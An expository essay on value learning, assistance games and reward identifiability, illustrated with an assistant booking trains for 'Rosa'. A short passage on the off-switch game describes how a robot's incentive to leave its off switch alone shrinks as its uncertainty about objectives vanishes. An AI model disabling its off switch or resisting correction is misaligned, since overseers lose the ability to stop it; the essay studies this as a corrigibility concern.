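# Can a Value-Learning Agent's Uncertainty About Its Principal's Objectives Vanish?

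## An agent that must learn what a person wants

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which engineers build a system to serve a person without first writing down what the person wants. The system has to work that out from evidence, mostly from what the person does. The usual alternative, fixing a goal in advance, can go wrong in simple ways. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook case of a robot vacuum cleaner whose designer wants a clean floor but rewards the robot for the act of cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is then to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over.

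Suppose a software assistant books trains for a woman named Rosa. The assistant is the agent, the learning system that acts for someone whose objective it does not know. Rosa is the principal, the person whose objective the agent has to serve. Her objective is the function that ranks outcomes for her, called a utility function or reward function in the literature. Say she mainly wants either to save money or to save time. These two candidate objectives make up the agent's hypothesis set, which contains every objective to which it gives positive probability at the start.

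The agent's aim, to do well by Rosa, stays fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning. The robot should learn that the person wants coffee, but it should not come to want coffee itself.

### Reading a choice

From its dealings with other travellers, suppose, the assistant starts with a probability of 0.3 that Rosa wants to save money and 0.7 that she wants to save time. This is its prior. Rosa then buys a ticket herself and picks the slow, cheap train over the fast, expensive one. How far that should move the assistant depends on the likelihood, the probability of her choice under each objective. Suppose a money-saver picks the slow train 80 times in 100 and a time-saver 20 times in 100. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

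$$P(\text{money} \mid \text{slow}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

This result, the posterior, becomes the prior for the next ticket. A second slow train raises the probability to about 0.87. Ten in a row raise it to 0.999998, provided that Rosa's slips are independent of each other. The probability never reaches exactly 1, because a time-saver could buy ten slow tickets by mistake, with a probability of about one in ten million.

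The 80 and the 20 stand for a model of human error. An assistant that took Rosa to be perfectly rational would rule out "save money" for good the first time she bought a fast ticket by accident. Researchers therefore usually assume that people are noisily rational: they choose better options more often than worse ones, with a stated error rate. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a standard formula for a choice between two options:

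$$P(\text{choose } a) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-U/\beta)}$$

Here $U$ is how much more option $a$ is worth to the person than the alternative, and $\beta$ is the amount of noise. With $\beta$ near zero the person always takes the better option, and with a very large $\beta$ she might as well toss a coin. An 80 per cent success rate corresponds to a gap in value of about 1.39 times $\beta$. Double the gap and the rate rises to 94 per cent, so in this model people err mostly where little is at stake. (The symbol needs some care. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, multiply by $\beta$ where the formula above divides by it, so their large $\beta$ means a nearly faultless human.)

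The assumed error rate matters a good deal in practice. In their work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task and varied how close to optimal the robot expected its human teacher to be. The human lost least when the robot expected an intermediate amount of noise. A robot learns nothing if it expects random behaviour, but if it expects exactly optimal behaviour, many different objectives predict the same path and the human has no way to signal which one is hers.

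### The assistance game

Up to here the assistant has only watched. Once Rosa knows that it will act on what it sees, she has a reason to behave differently, and a model that treats her as a solitary expert will misread her. Older work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, did treat people that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced it with a game in which both players receive the reward that the principal's objective prescribes, and only the principal knows that objective. They named it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL); "assistance game" is now the commoner name. Formally it is a tuple

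$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

with these parts:

- $S$, the possible states of the world;
- $A^H$ and $A^R$, the actions open to the principal (H for human) and to the agent (R for robot);
- $T$, the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- $\Theta$, the possible values of a parameter $\theta$ that stands for the principal's objective;
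- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the reward, which is the same for both players;
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, the prior over starting states and objectives;
- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a starting state and a value of $\theta$ drawn from $P_0$. Only the principal observes $\theta$. In each round, both players observe the state, act, and see each other's action. The agent's policy may depend only on the states and actions it has observed, so it can learn about $\theta$ only from the principal's behaviour. The objective does not change during play. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the agent's posterior over $\theta$.

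Their example is a small office-supplies business. The principal first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the principal and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$. The robot initially treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Let $\theta$ be 0.49, a slight preference for staples. If the principal ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, instead of 50 of each, worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which loses 0.02 now but gains 4.1 later. For any $\theta$, two staples followed by 90 are worth $92(1-\theta)$, and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. These are equal at $\theta = 41/92$, about 0.446. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell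 and colleagues compute, the principal makes one of each for any $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas someone acting alone would do so only at 0.5.

So the same two staples imply that $\theta$ is below 0.446 if the principal is teaching and below 0.5 otherwise. The difference is small here but can be larger in other cases. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study a person and a robot who build a shape out of blocks. At one point, placing a block on the side is the only good move for the first of two shapes, while the side and the top are equally good for the second. Suppose the person wants the first shape, the robot's prior for it is 0.3, and the robot assumes the person is perfectly rational but acts as if alone. Placing a block on the side then has probability 1 under the first shape and 1/2 under the second. The posterior for the first shape rises to $0.3/(0.3 + 0.35)$, about 0.46, and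 assuming a higher degree of rationality cannot raise it further. The robot still thinks the second shape is more likely and builds it, and the person has no move that would stop it. A robot that expects the person to consider how it will interpret her choice can identify the shape at once.

### What the players take for granted

This kind of teaching works only if the principal can predict how the agent will interpret her actions and the agent knows that she is predicting it. The model assumes both. The two players know the prior $P_0$, so, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note, either can compute the agent's belief under any given human policy. But the principal's calculation helps her only if she also knows that the agent starts from that prior, and the agent can rely on her calculation only if it knows that she knows this, and so on. In effect, the model treats the prior and the rules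 of the game as common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Their optimal pair of policies is the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the principal learned $\theta$, and they call it clearly infeasible to program both players in that way.

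The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example of what common knowledge adds. Every student in a class already knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows it. Then one of them says aloud that he will be late again. Each student now knows that the others know, though nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

In game theory, a common prior is the assumption that all players start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed since. The assistance game includes this assumption, which theorists dispute. A player's belief hierarchy consists of their beliefs about the objectives, their beliefs about the other player's beliefs about the objectives, and so on without end. The assistant's 0.63 for "save money" is a first-order belief. The probability it assigns to Rosa believing it holds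 this figure is part of its second-order belief. Since nobody can write down an infinite list, the economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1967 to give each player a type, a compact label that encodes one whole hierarchy. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, treat types strictly as a modelling device for representing the belief hierarchies of real people.

### Three meanings of "vanish"

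The claim that an agent's uncertainty vanishes can mean at least three things, and an argument that proves one of them may not prove the others.

Uncertainty vanishes, in the most natural sense, when the posterior concentrates on one objective, whose probability approaches 1, as it does after Rosa's ten slow trains. That objective may still be wrong, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the candidates on the agent's list. If the true objective is missing from the list, a false one may receive nearly all the probability. The person may not even have a utility function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) distinguishes doubt about which utility function a person has from doubt about whether the person has one at all. An agent whose hypotheses are all utility functions cannot represent the second doubt, however broad its prior.

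An agent can also remain uncertain but have no reason to inquire further, because no evidence it can obtain would change its uncertainty. In the office-supplies example, the principal has taught the robot by making two staples, and the robot now works alone. Its posterior is spread evenly from 0 to 0.446, but it has nothing left to observe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that its best course is then to act on the mean, about 0.22, exactly as a robot certain of 0.22 would. In *The Off-Switch Game*, they recall the general rule that an agent unable to learn more about its reward function can replace the distribution with its mean and lose nothing. The uncertainty would matter again if the principal came back and made a paperclip, because the robot would then have new evidence.

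In the most demanding sense, uncertainty vanishes when no doubt remains at any level of the belief hierarchy, which game theorists call complete information. Bach and Perea (2020), in *Incomplete Information and Iterated Strict Dominance*, contrast it with the general case, in which each player has a set of possible utility functions. Under complete information, each player has only one possible utility function, and all the utility functions are common knowledge. They also prove which beliefs a single player must hold for information to be complete. Complete information covers only objectives, so players may still be uncertain about what the others will do.

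Concentration does not guarantee complete information, as Rosa's case shows. Suppose the assistant found the receipts for her ten slow trains in her mailbox, and treat its posterior of 0.999998 as certainty. Rosa does not know whether it has read them. She gives even odds that it has, and otherwise expects it to be at its prior of 0.3, in which case it would book the fast train. The right ticket is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. If she buys the right ticket herself, the bother reduces its value to 0.8. Handing over the job has an expected value of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$, so she buys the ticket herself. The assistant is certain of her objective and would have got her 1, so she loses 0.2 because she is unsure what it believes. A message from the assistant that it had read the receipts would have the same effect as the remark in the classroom, provided she trusted it and both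 knew that the other had seen it.

### Why the question matters

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proposed that a machine would accept correction because it is uncertain about objectives. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises Russell's principles: the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. These principles don't specify how long the uncertainty lasts. In the off-switch game, a simple model of a robot that can disable its own off switch, the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone shrinks to zero as its uncertainty does. Yet the paper that introduced the assistance game ends with the hope of machines that "provably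 converge to the right purpose", which would remove that uncertainty. The aims of correctability and convergence therefore conflict unless something else keeps a confident agent correctable.

The argument remains current in the field. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the human is boundedly rational, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her utility. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) still draws on assistance games for the view that an agent should remain uncertain about its principal and preserve her means of correcting or stopping it.

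Anyone judging whether a particular agent's uncertainty can disappear should therefore first ask whether behaviour can distinguish the candidate objectives at all. If it can, the next question is whether the agent's belief settles, and on the right objective. After that come the higher levels of the hierarchy: what the agent must believe about the principal's own beliefs, when both sides share certainty, and what happens when person and machine misjudge each other. The last two questions are whether a trained model meets the assumptions behind the proofs and what the agent does once little doubt is left.

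## Whether behaviour can tell the candidate objectives apart

The assistant that books Rosa's trains became almost certain of her objective because its two candidates, saving money and saving time, predicted different ticket choices. A third candidate is avoiding tunnels. On Rosa's home line, the fast train runs through a long tunnel and the slow one stays above ground, so perhaps she takes the slow train because she hates tunnels. Suppose that someone who hates tunnels picks the slow train 80 times in 100, as a money-saver does.

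For two objectives $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, Bayes' rule is easiest to read as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\theta_1 \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(\theta_2 \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)} \times \frac{P(x_1 \mid \theta_1)}{P(x_1 \mid \theta_2)} \times \cdots \times \frac{P(x_n \mid \theta_1)}{P(x_n \mid \theta_2)}$$

Each choice $x$ multiplies the ratio by how much more probable that choice is under $\theta_1$ than under $\theta_2$. If both objectives give every observable choice the same probability, every factor is 1 and the ratio never changes. Suppose the assistant starts with probabilities of 0.25 for money, 0.25 for tunnels and 0.5 for time. After ten choices of the slow train, the probability of "save time" has dropped below one in a million, and the other two are each practically 0.5. Ten thousand more tickets on the same line would still leave both close to 0.5.

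A better algorithm would not help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes this limit as a property of the model, because if two reward functions produce the same distribution of data, no estimator that uses only those data can distinguish them. An objective is identifiable only if the agent can obtain evidence that distinguishes it from every rival. For Rosa, that evidence is available on a coastal line where the cheap train is the one that uses the tunnel.

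### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the reward functions under which an observed policy (a rule that gives the person's action in each situation) is optimal. This set is large and always includes the constant reward, which gives every outcome the same value. Someone who is indifferent between all outcomes acts optimally whatever they do, so no behaviour rules this reward out if the agent assumes perfect rationality.

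Rescaling rewards or adding a constant to them also does not change behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of four states with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) or (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). The two lists lead to the same choices in every environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and consider it superficial, because both lists express the same incentives.

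Noise in the person's choices can help the agent tell some objectives apart. An indifferent Rosa would pick the slow train half the time, so ten slow trains in a row are about 110 times as probable if she is saving money as if she is indifferent. Doubling all her rewards would make her mistakes rarer, which an agent could detect if it knew the noise level $\beta$. If it has to estimate $\beta$ as well, it again can't determine the scale of her rewards, because doubling the rewards and $\beta$ together doesn't change any prediction.

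A less obvious ambiguity comes from a method for speeding up training. Designers sometimes give a learning system extra rewards along the way, for instance for getting closer to a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that such extras are safe if they have a particular form, potential shaping, and traced some well-known bugs to extras that lack it. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and replace the reward $R$ by

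$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole course of events $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the added terms sum to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because every term except $-\Phi(s_0)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the leftover at the far end shrinks to zero as $\gamma^n$ does. Every plan that starts in $s_0$ therefore loses the same amount, and the best plan stays the best. Noise does not help the agent here, because error rates depend only on differences in value between the actions open in a state, and shaping lowers all of those values by the same $\Phi(s)$.

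Suppose Rosa can take a fast train straight to the office, worth 5 to her, or a local train to an interchange, worth 2, and then a connection, worth 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the route through the interchange is worth $2 + 0.9 \times 4 = 5.6$, so she slightly prefers it. Now let $\Phi$ be 3 at home, 10 at the interchange and 0 at the office. The fast train is then worth 2, the local train $2 + 9 - 3 = 8$, and the connection $4 - 10 = -6$. The route through the interchange is worth $8 - 0.9 \times 6 = 2.6$, still 0.6 more than the fast train. Rosa therefore makes the same choices, with the same error rate, whether she quite likes both legs of the journey or loves getting to the interchange and hates leaving it.

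### When the ambiguity does harm

An agent that only has to book Rosa's usual commute can use either set of numbers. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turn this into a general criterion in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ be whatever the agent wants to compute from $R$, such as the best policy. Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the choice of $g$. It is harmless if any two rewards with the same $f$ also have the same $g$.

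Rosa's real objective and the shaped version both fit everything she has done so far. Then one morning the railway cancels the connection, and anyone who takes the local train gets stuck at the interchange. Under her real objective, the local train is now worth 2 and the fast train 5, but under the shaped version they are worth 8 and 2. If the agent has settled on the shaped version and carries its numbers over, it sends her to an interchange with no onward train.

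Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem can be much worse. If a train arrives early half the time and late half the time, a reward of 10 for early and 0 for late averages 5, and so does the reverse. Rosa's decision whether to board depends only on the average, so it is compatible with both rewards. If the operator then improves the service to 90 per cent early, the averages become 9 and 1. In general, if the odds of what follows an action differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any value, some reward fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The theorem requires rewards that depend on how an action turns out. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, a higher reward for one outcome can't offset a lower reward for another, though the shaping problem at the interchange remains. Rosa probably does prefer to arrive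 early, but readers who find this obvious are relying on their prior rather than on her tickets.

The same authors worked out what an unlimited amount of several kinds of evidence would leave open, for a fixed environment and a person who behaves exactly as the model assumes:

| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, including every action that ties for best | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal |
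| Noisily rational behaviour with a known noise level | Potential shaping, and trades between the outcomes of an action that preserve its average |
| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length | Only the reward for impossible events |
| Error-free comparisons between the same stretches | Positive rescaling and the reward for impossible events; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
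| Choices between lotteries over whole courses of events | Positive rescaling, shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the reward for events that cannot be reached |

Noisy comparisons can rule out more candidate objectives than error-free ones because the error rate indicates how strongly a person prefers one option to another. If she picks the better option 94 times in 100 in one comparison and 80 times in 100 in another, she sees twice as large a gap in the first. Error-free answers would show only which option she prefers. This advantage depends on the errors having exactly the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues warn that people are rarely perfectly optimal or noisily rational in the textbook sense.

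For a single environment, later work has extended the negative result more than it has softened it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for very general state and action spaces, that noisily optimal behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and events that never occur. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts the ambiguity and uses a least-squares rule to select one reward from the compatible set. This gives an estimator a unique target, but no reason to think that the selected reward is Rosa's.

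### What varied environments and chosen questions recover

The cancelled connection is also the cure. An agent that watched Rosa on such a morning would see her take the fast train, which the shaped numbers make improbable. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how far this idea goes. They assume that the person maximises her reward plus a bonus for randomness, which produces noisily rational choices with a noise level $\lambda$. Given her policy $\pi$ in one environment, the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

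$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where $T$ gives the probability of each next state and $v$ is any function of the state whatever. The $v$ terms are potential shaping again, with $\Phi = -v$. With ten states and three actions in each, the reward consists of 30 numbers, of which the policy fixes 20 and leaves 10 free. As Cao and colleagues explain, behaviour mixes what a person gets now with what she expects to get later, and one environment gives no way to separate the two.

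Observing Rosa in a second environment can tell the two sets of rewards apart. Suppose she becomes less patient, so that the value of the next leg counts for half instead of nine tenths. Under her real rewards, the route through the interchange falls to $2 + 0.5 \times 4 = 4$, below the fast train's 5. Under the shaped rewards, it rises to $8 - 0.5 \times 6 = 5$, above the fast train's 2. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies, observed under different discount factors or sufficiently different transition probabilities, determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland and colleagues, 2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this to work with two experts. It also gives a version for experts who differ only in how they discount the future, so a change of patience alone does not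 always suffice. A deadline can also help, since a person's behaviour shifts as time runs out while her objective stays the same. Cao and colleagues prove that an agent observing her under a deadline can recover the reward up to a constant if it knows what the final state is worth to her and her actions lead to a sufficient variety of states.

These theorems assume that the agent knows the noise level, the transition probabilities and the discount factors, and that it knows the person's objective was the same on both occasions. They also assume it knows her exact policy, which takes a lot of data to estimate. The reward depends on the logarithm of each choice probability, so the agent has to estimate even the rarest ones well. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) gives an error bound for exact recovery that scales with one divided by the probability of the rarest action, a factor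 that grows exponentially in the worst case. If Rosa takes the fast train once in a thousand trips, the agent will need many thousands of trips to measure how much she dislikes it. The paper therefore aims only for a reward that approximately preserves the players' strategic behaviour, and shows that data from one fixed pair of policies may not be enough even for that.

A value-learning agent does better if it can choose what to observe. Amin and Singh describe a grid of squares in which an observed agent always walks to square $x$. It may value only $x$, or it may also value square $y$, which lies on the way. When new walls put $x$ at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most 4, the agent goes to $y$, which shows that it values $y$ too. In their simulations, one square of a 10-by-10 grid had a reward of 10 and five others had a reward of 1. The best estimate they got from any single maze was still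 off by more than 5 for some square.

They prove that if the experimenter can build any environment, the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the accuracy required. The procedure first finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs, as in a knockout tournament. It then offers a choice between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, halving the range of possible odds after each answer. For 100 states and an accuracy of one hundredth of the range, I count about seven rounds to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles.

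That makes 21 experiments, each testing many states at once. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person whose reward depends only on her current state. The experiments also require complete control over her surroundings, which Amin and Singh themselves call unrealistic. Asking people about imagined gambles is easier than building real ones, but it works only if they answer as they would act.

Even when the principal actively teaches the agent, as in the assistance game, the agent still needs experience of varied environments. Amin, Jiang and Singh note in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game takes place in a single environment, where the ambiguity persists. A principal who plays that game well has no reason to signal a difference between two objectives if it never affects what the agent should do in that environment, even though the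 difference may matter in the agent's next job.

### Objectives and ways of planning

Every positive result so far assumes that the agent knows how an objective turns into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call whatever turns a person's reward function into her policy a planner, which includes her rationality, biases and mistakes. An agent sees only the policy $\pi$, and any pair of planner $p$ and reward $R$ with $p(R) = \pi$ fits it. Every reward fits with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$.

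A more troubling pair comes from turning everything upside down. Define the anti-planner $-p$ as the planner that treats each reward as $p$ would treat its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

A Rosa who wants to save money and plans sensibly buys the same tickets as a Rosa who wants to waste money and reliably acts against her wishes. The equation covers her policy in all situations, so watching her use a new railway line will not show which one she is. Asking her will not help either, because her answer is also behaviour, and the second Rosa also says that she wants to save money.

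Suppose the assistant starts with the previous section's priors, 0.3 for money and 0.7 for time, but now allows one chance in 1,000 that Rosa is perverse and picks the train she likes *less* 80 times in 100. After many slow trains, two explanations remain plausible. Rosa is either a sensible money-saver, with a prior of $0.3 \times 0.999 = 0.2997$, or a perverse time-saver, with a prior of $0.7 \times 0.001 = 0.0007$. The probability of "save money" therefore levels off at 0.9977. It reached 0.999998 earlier only because the assistant's hypotheses did not include a perverse Rosa.

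Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, and a Bayesian agent can do the same by giving simpler hypotheses a higher prior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy and takes only one short extra instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But a few degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the policy. One combines a planner that always outputs $\pi$ with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that picks the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else, which implies that Rosa wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake.

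The true account is probably longer, because it has to record her biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, an effect that is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. That the true account is longer is their conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments, since nobody can write that account down and measure it. If they are right, a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate accounts over the true one.

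I find their case against simplicity weaker for the upside-down pair.

The two minus signs add only a little length, but even a small difference matters under a prior that halves with every extra bit. If the signs add ten bits, the sensible account starts about 1,000 times as probable as the perverse one. The programming language used to measure length determines which account gets the advantage and how large it is, and no amount of behaviour will change that advantage afterwards.

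Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever an agent does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible. The principal's behaviour alone excludes no reward function, so it cannot rule out that this one is the principal's.

They propose adding what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. People evidently share some of these, because they constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree. Even a modest assumption can help a lot. Suppose the assistant assumes that Rosa wants to pay less when two tickets are otherwise identical, and that she plans in the same way across all her purchases. If she then regularly buys the cheaper ticket, the assistant can rule out the perverse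 planner, and her other choices become informative again.

Noisy rationality is an assumption of the same kind, but it is much stronger and often false. People err in systematic ways, and an agent that assumes errors are random will eventually take a repeated mistake for a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a middle course they consider promising, which is to use a flexible model of the planner that starts out noisily rational and then adapts to the person's behaviour.

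Evidence from inside the decision-maker might also help. In their example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and believe she has the better hand because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe he has the better hand because he seems confident. Examining the procedure she follows could settle which explanation is right, but only if the observer knows what its parts represent, and nobody can reliably determine that for a human brain.

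### A test for each pair

All this reduces to a check that one can carry out on paper before the agent sees any data. List the hypotheses, each consisting of an objective and an account of how the person chooses. For each pair of them, name a situation or question $x$ that the agent can really obtain, and an answer $y$, such that

$$P(y \mid x, h_1) \neq P(y \mid x, h_2)$$

For Rosa the list might look like this:

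| Pair | Situation that separates them | Probability of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Save money or save time | Home line, slow train | 80% or 20% |
| Save money or avoid tunnels | Coastal line, cheap train through the tunnel | 80% or 20% |
| Real or shaped rewards for the commute | A morning without the connection, fast train | More or less than 50% |
| Rewards in euros or in cents, noise rescaled to match | None | Always equal |
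| Sensible money-saver or perverse time-saver | None | Always equal |

The size of the difference also matters. If the two objectives give a choice probabilities of 51 and 49 per cent, the choice passes the test, but the agent needs about a thousand times as many observations to get the same expected weight of evidence as it would if the probabilities were 80 and 20. The situation must also occur. If Rosa never travels on the coastal line and nobody asks her about it, money and tunnels remain at even odds.

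Where the last column shows no difference, the designer can compare the choices the two hypotheses imply in every situation where the agent may have to act. The euro and cent hypotheses always imply the same ticket, so the designer can merge them without loss. The sensible money-saver and perverse time-saver hypotheses imply opposite tickets, and more data will not show which is right. The designer has to write down an assumption about Rosa that rules one out, or accept that this part of the agent's uncertainty is permanent.

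## Whether the agent's belief settles, and on the right objective

Suppose the designer has made such a list for Rosa and two candidates remain, saving money and saving time, which again assign the slow train probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The assistant starts by giving each candidate a probability of one half. Each time Rosa takes the slow train, the assistant multiplies the odds on saving money by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each time she takes the fast train, it divides them by 4. The logarithm of the odds is easier to follow because each choice moves it up or down by the same amount, ln 4, or about 1.39.

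If Rosa does want to save money, the average step is

$$0.8 \ln 4 - 0.2 \ln 4 = 0.6 \ln 4 \approx 0.83$$

A probability of 99 per cent corresponds to log-odds of ln 99, about 4.6, so the assistant needs about 6 choices to reach it. The exact average is 6.7, because odds of 64 to 1 fall just short of 99 per cent and the assistant must see four more slow trains than fast ones. Starting from 0.3, as in the earlier example, would take about one more choice.

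A run of slips can mislead the assistant for a while. In one case in 257, it becomes more than 99 per cent sure of "save time" before it becomes that sure of "save money". But its odds at that point are 256 to 1, which correspond to exactly this rate of error. The assistant's confidence is reliable here because its model of Rosa is correct.

### What the theorems guarantee

Statisticians call a posterior consistent if it concentrates on the truth as data accumulate. For a short list of candidates, the proof takes a few lines. Let $p$ be the real probabilities of Rosa's choices, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that two candidate objectives predict. Each choice $x$ adds $\ln(p_1(x)/p_2(x))$ to the log-odds. If her choices are independent, the law of large numbers makes the average step approach

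$$\sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)} = D(p \,\|\, p_2) - D(p \,\|\, p_1), \qquad D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly $q$ predicts data drawn from $p$. It is zero if $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise. If the first objective is the true one, then $p = p_1$ and the average step is $D(p_1 \| p_2)$, which is positive because the two candidates predict different behaviour. The log-odds therefore grow in proportion to the number of choices, and the odds grow exponentially.

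The argument works only if the true objective is on the list with a positive prior, the account of how often Rosa makes mistakes is correct, and there continue to be choices on which the candidate objectives differ.

Joseph Doob proved a far more general version in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full proof. The theorem covers infinitely many candidates, as long as different candidates predict different data. The proof relies on the fact that an agent can't expect new data to raise or lower its belief on average. If the assistant gives "save money" a probability of 0.5, it expects a slow train with probability 0.5, which would raise "save money" to 0.8, and a fast train with probability 0.5, which would lower it to 0.2. The average is still 0.5. A number that stays between 0 and 1 and has no expected change must eventually settle, and since unlimited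 data would reveal the objective, the belief settles on the true one.

However, the expectation in this argument is the agent's own. Doob's theorem allows consistency to fail on a set of objectives with prior probability zero, so an agent that starts out certain of one wrong objective satisfies the theorem and stays wrong forever. Miller grants this but considers it an objection to bad priors. If an objective has finitely many parameters and the prior is spread over all their values, consistency can fail only on a set of zero volume. The theorem still can't be used to tell whether a particular objective belongs to that set, which *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) calls the theorem's major drawback.

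The exceptions can be much more serious when an objective has infinitely many parameters, as an arbitrary function of the state of the world may. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, recalls that Persi Diaconis and David Freedman found natural-looking priors that lead to inconsistency. Schwartz's 1965 theorem guarantees that belief converges on a particular objective if it is the true one, but requires stronger conditions. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) explains that the prior must put positive probability on every neighbourhood of the truth, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, and that statistical tests must exist that can reliably separate the truth from distant alternatives.

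Independence also matters, because an assistant that counts dependent decisions as independent becomes overconfident. Suppose Rosa's return ticket always matches her outward one, but the assistant counts them as two decisions. After three slow round trips the odds should be 64 to 1, but the assistant puts them at 4,096 to 1. It passes 99 per cent confidence after a lead of only two real decisions, when it has a one in 17 chance of being wrong. More trips will still lead it to the right objective. Shalizi proves that beliefs converge even when the data have complicated dependencies, as long as each hypothesis's average log-likelihood per observation settles down, and that worse hypotheses then lose probability exponentially.

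### Beliefs that can no longer move

Noisy choices never take the posterior to 1, as Rosa's ten slow trains showed, so later evidence can always bring it down again. A prior of zero can never rise, because Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood and the product is always zero. A very small prior only delays learning. If the assistant started with one chance in a million that Rosa wants to save money, it would need about 22 choices instead of 6 to reach 99 per cent.

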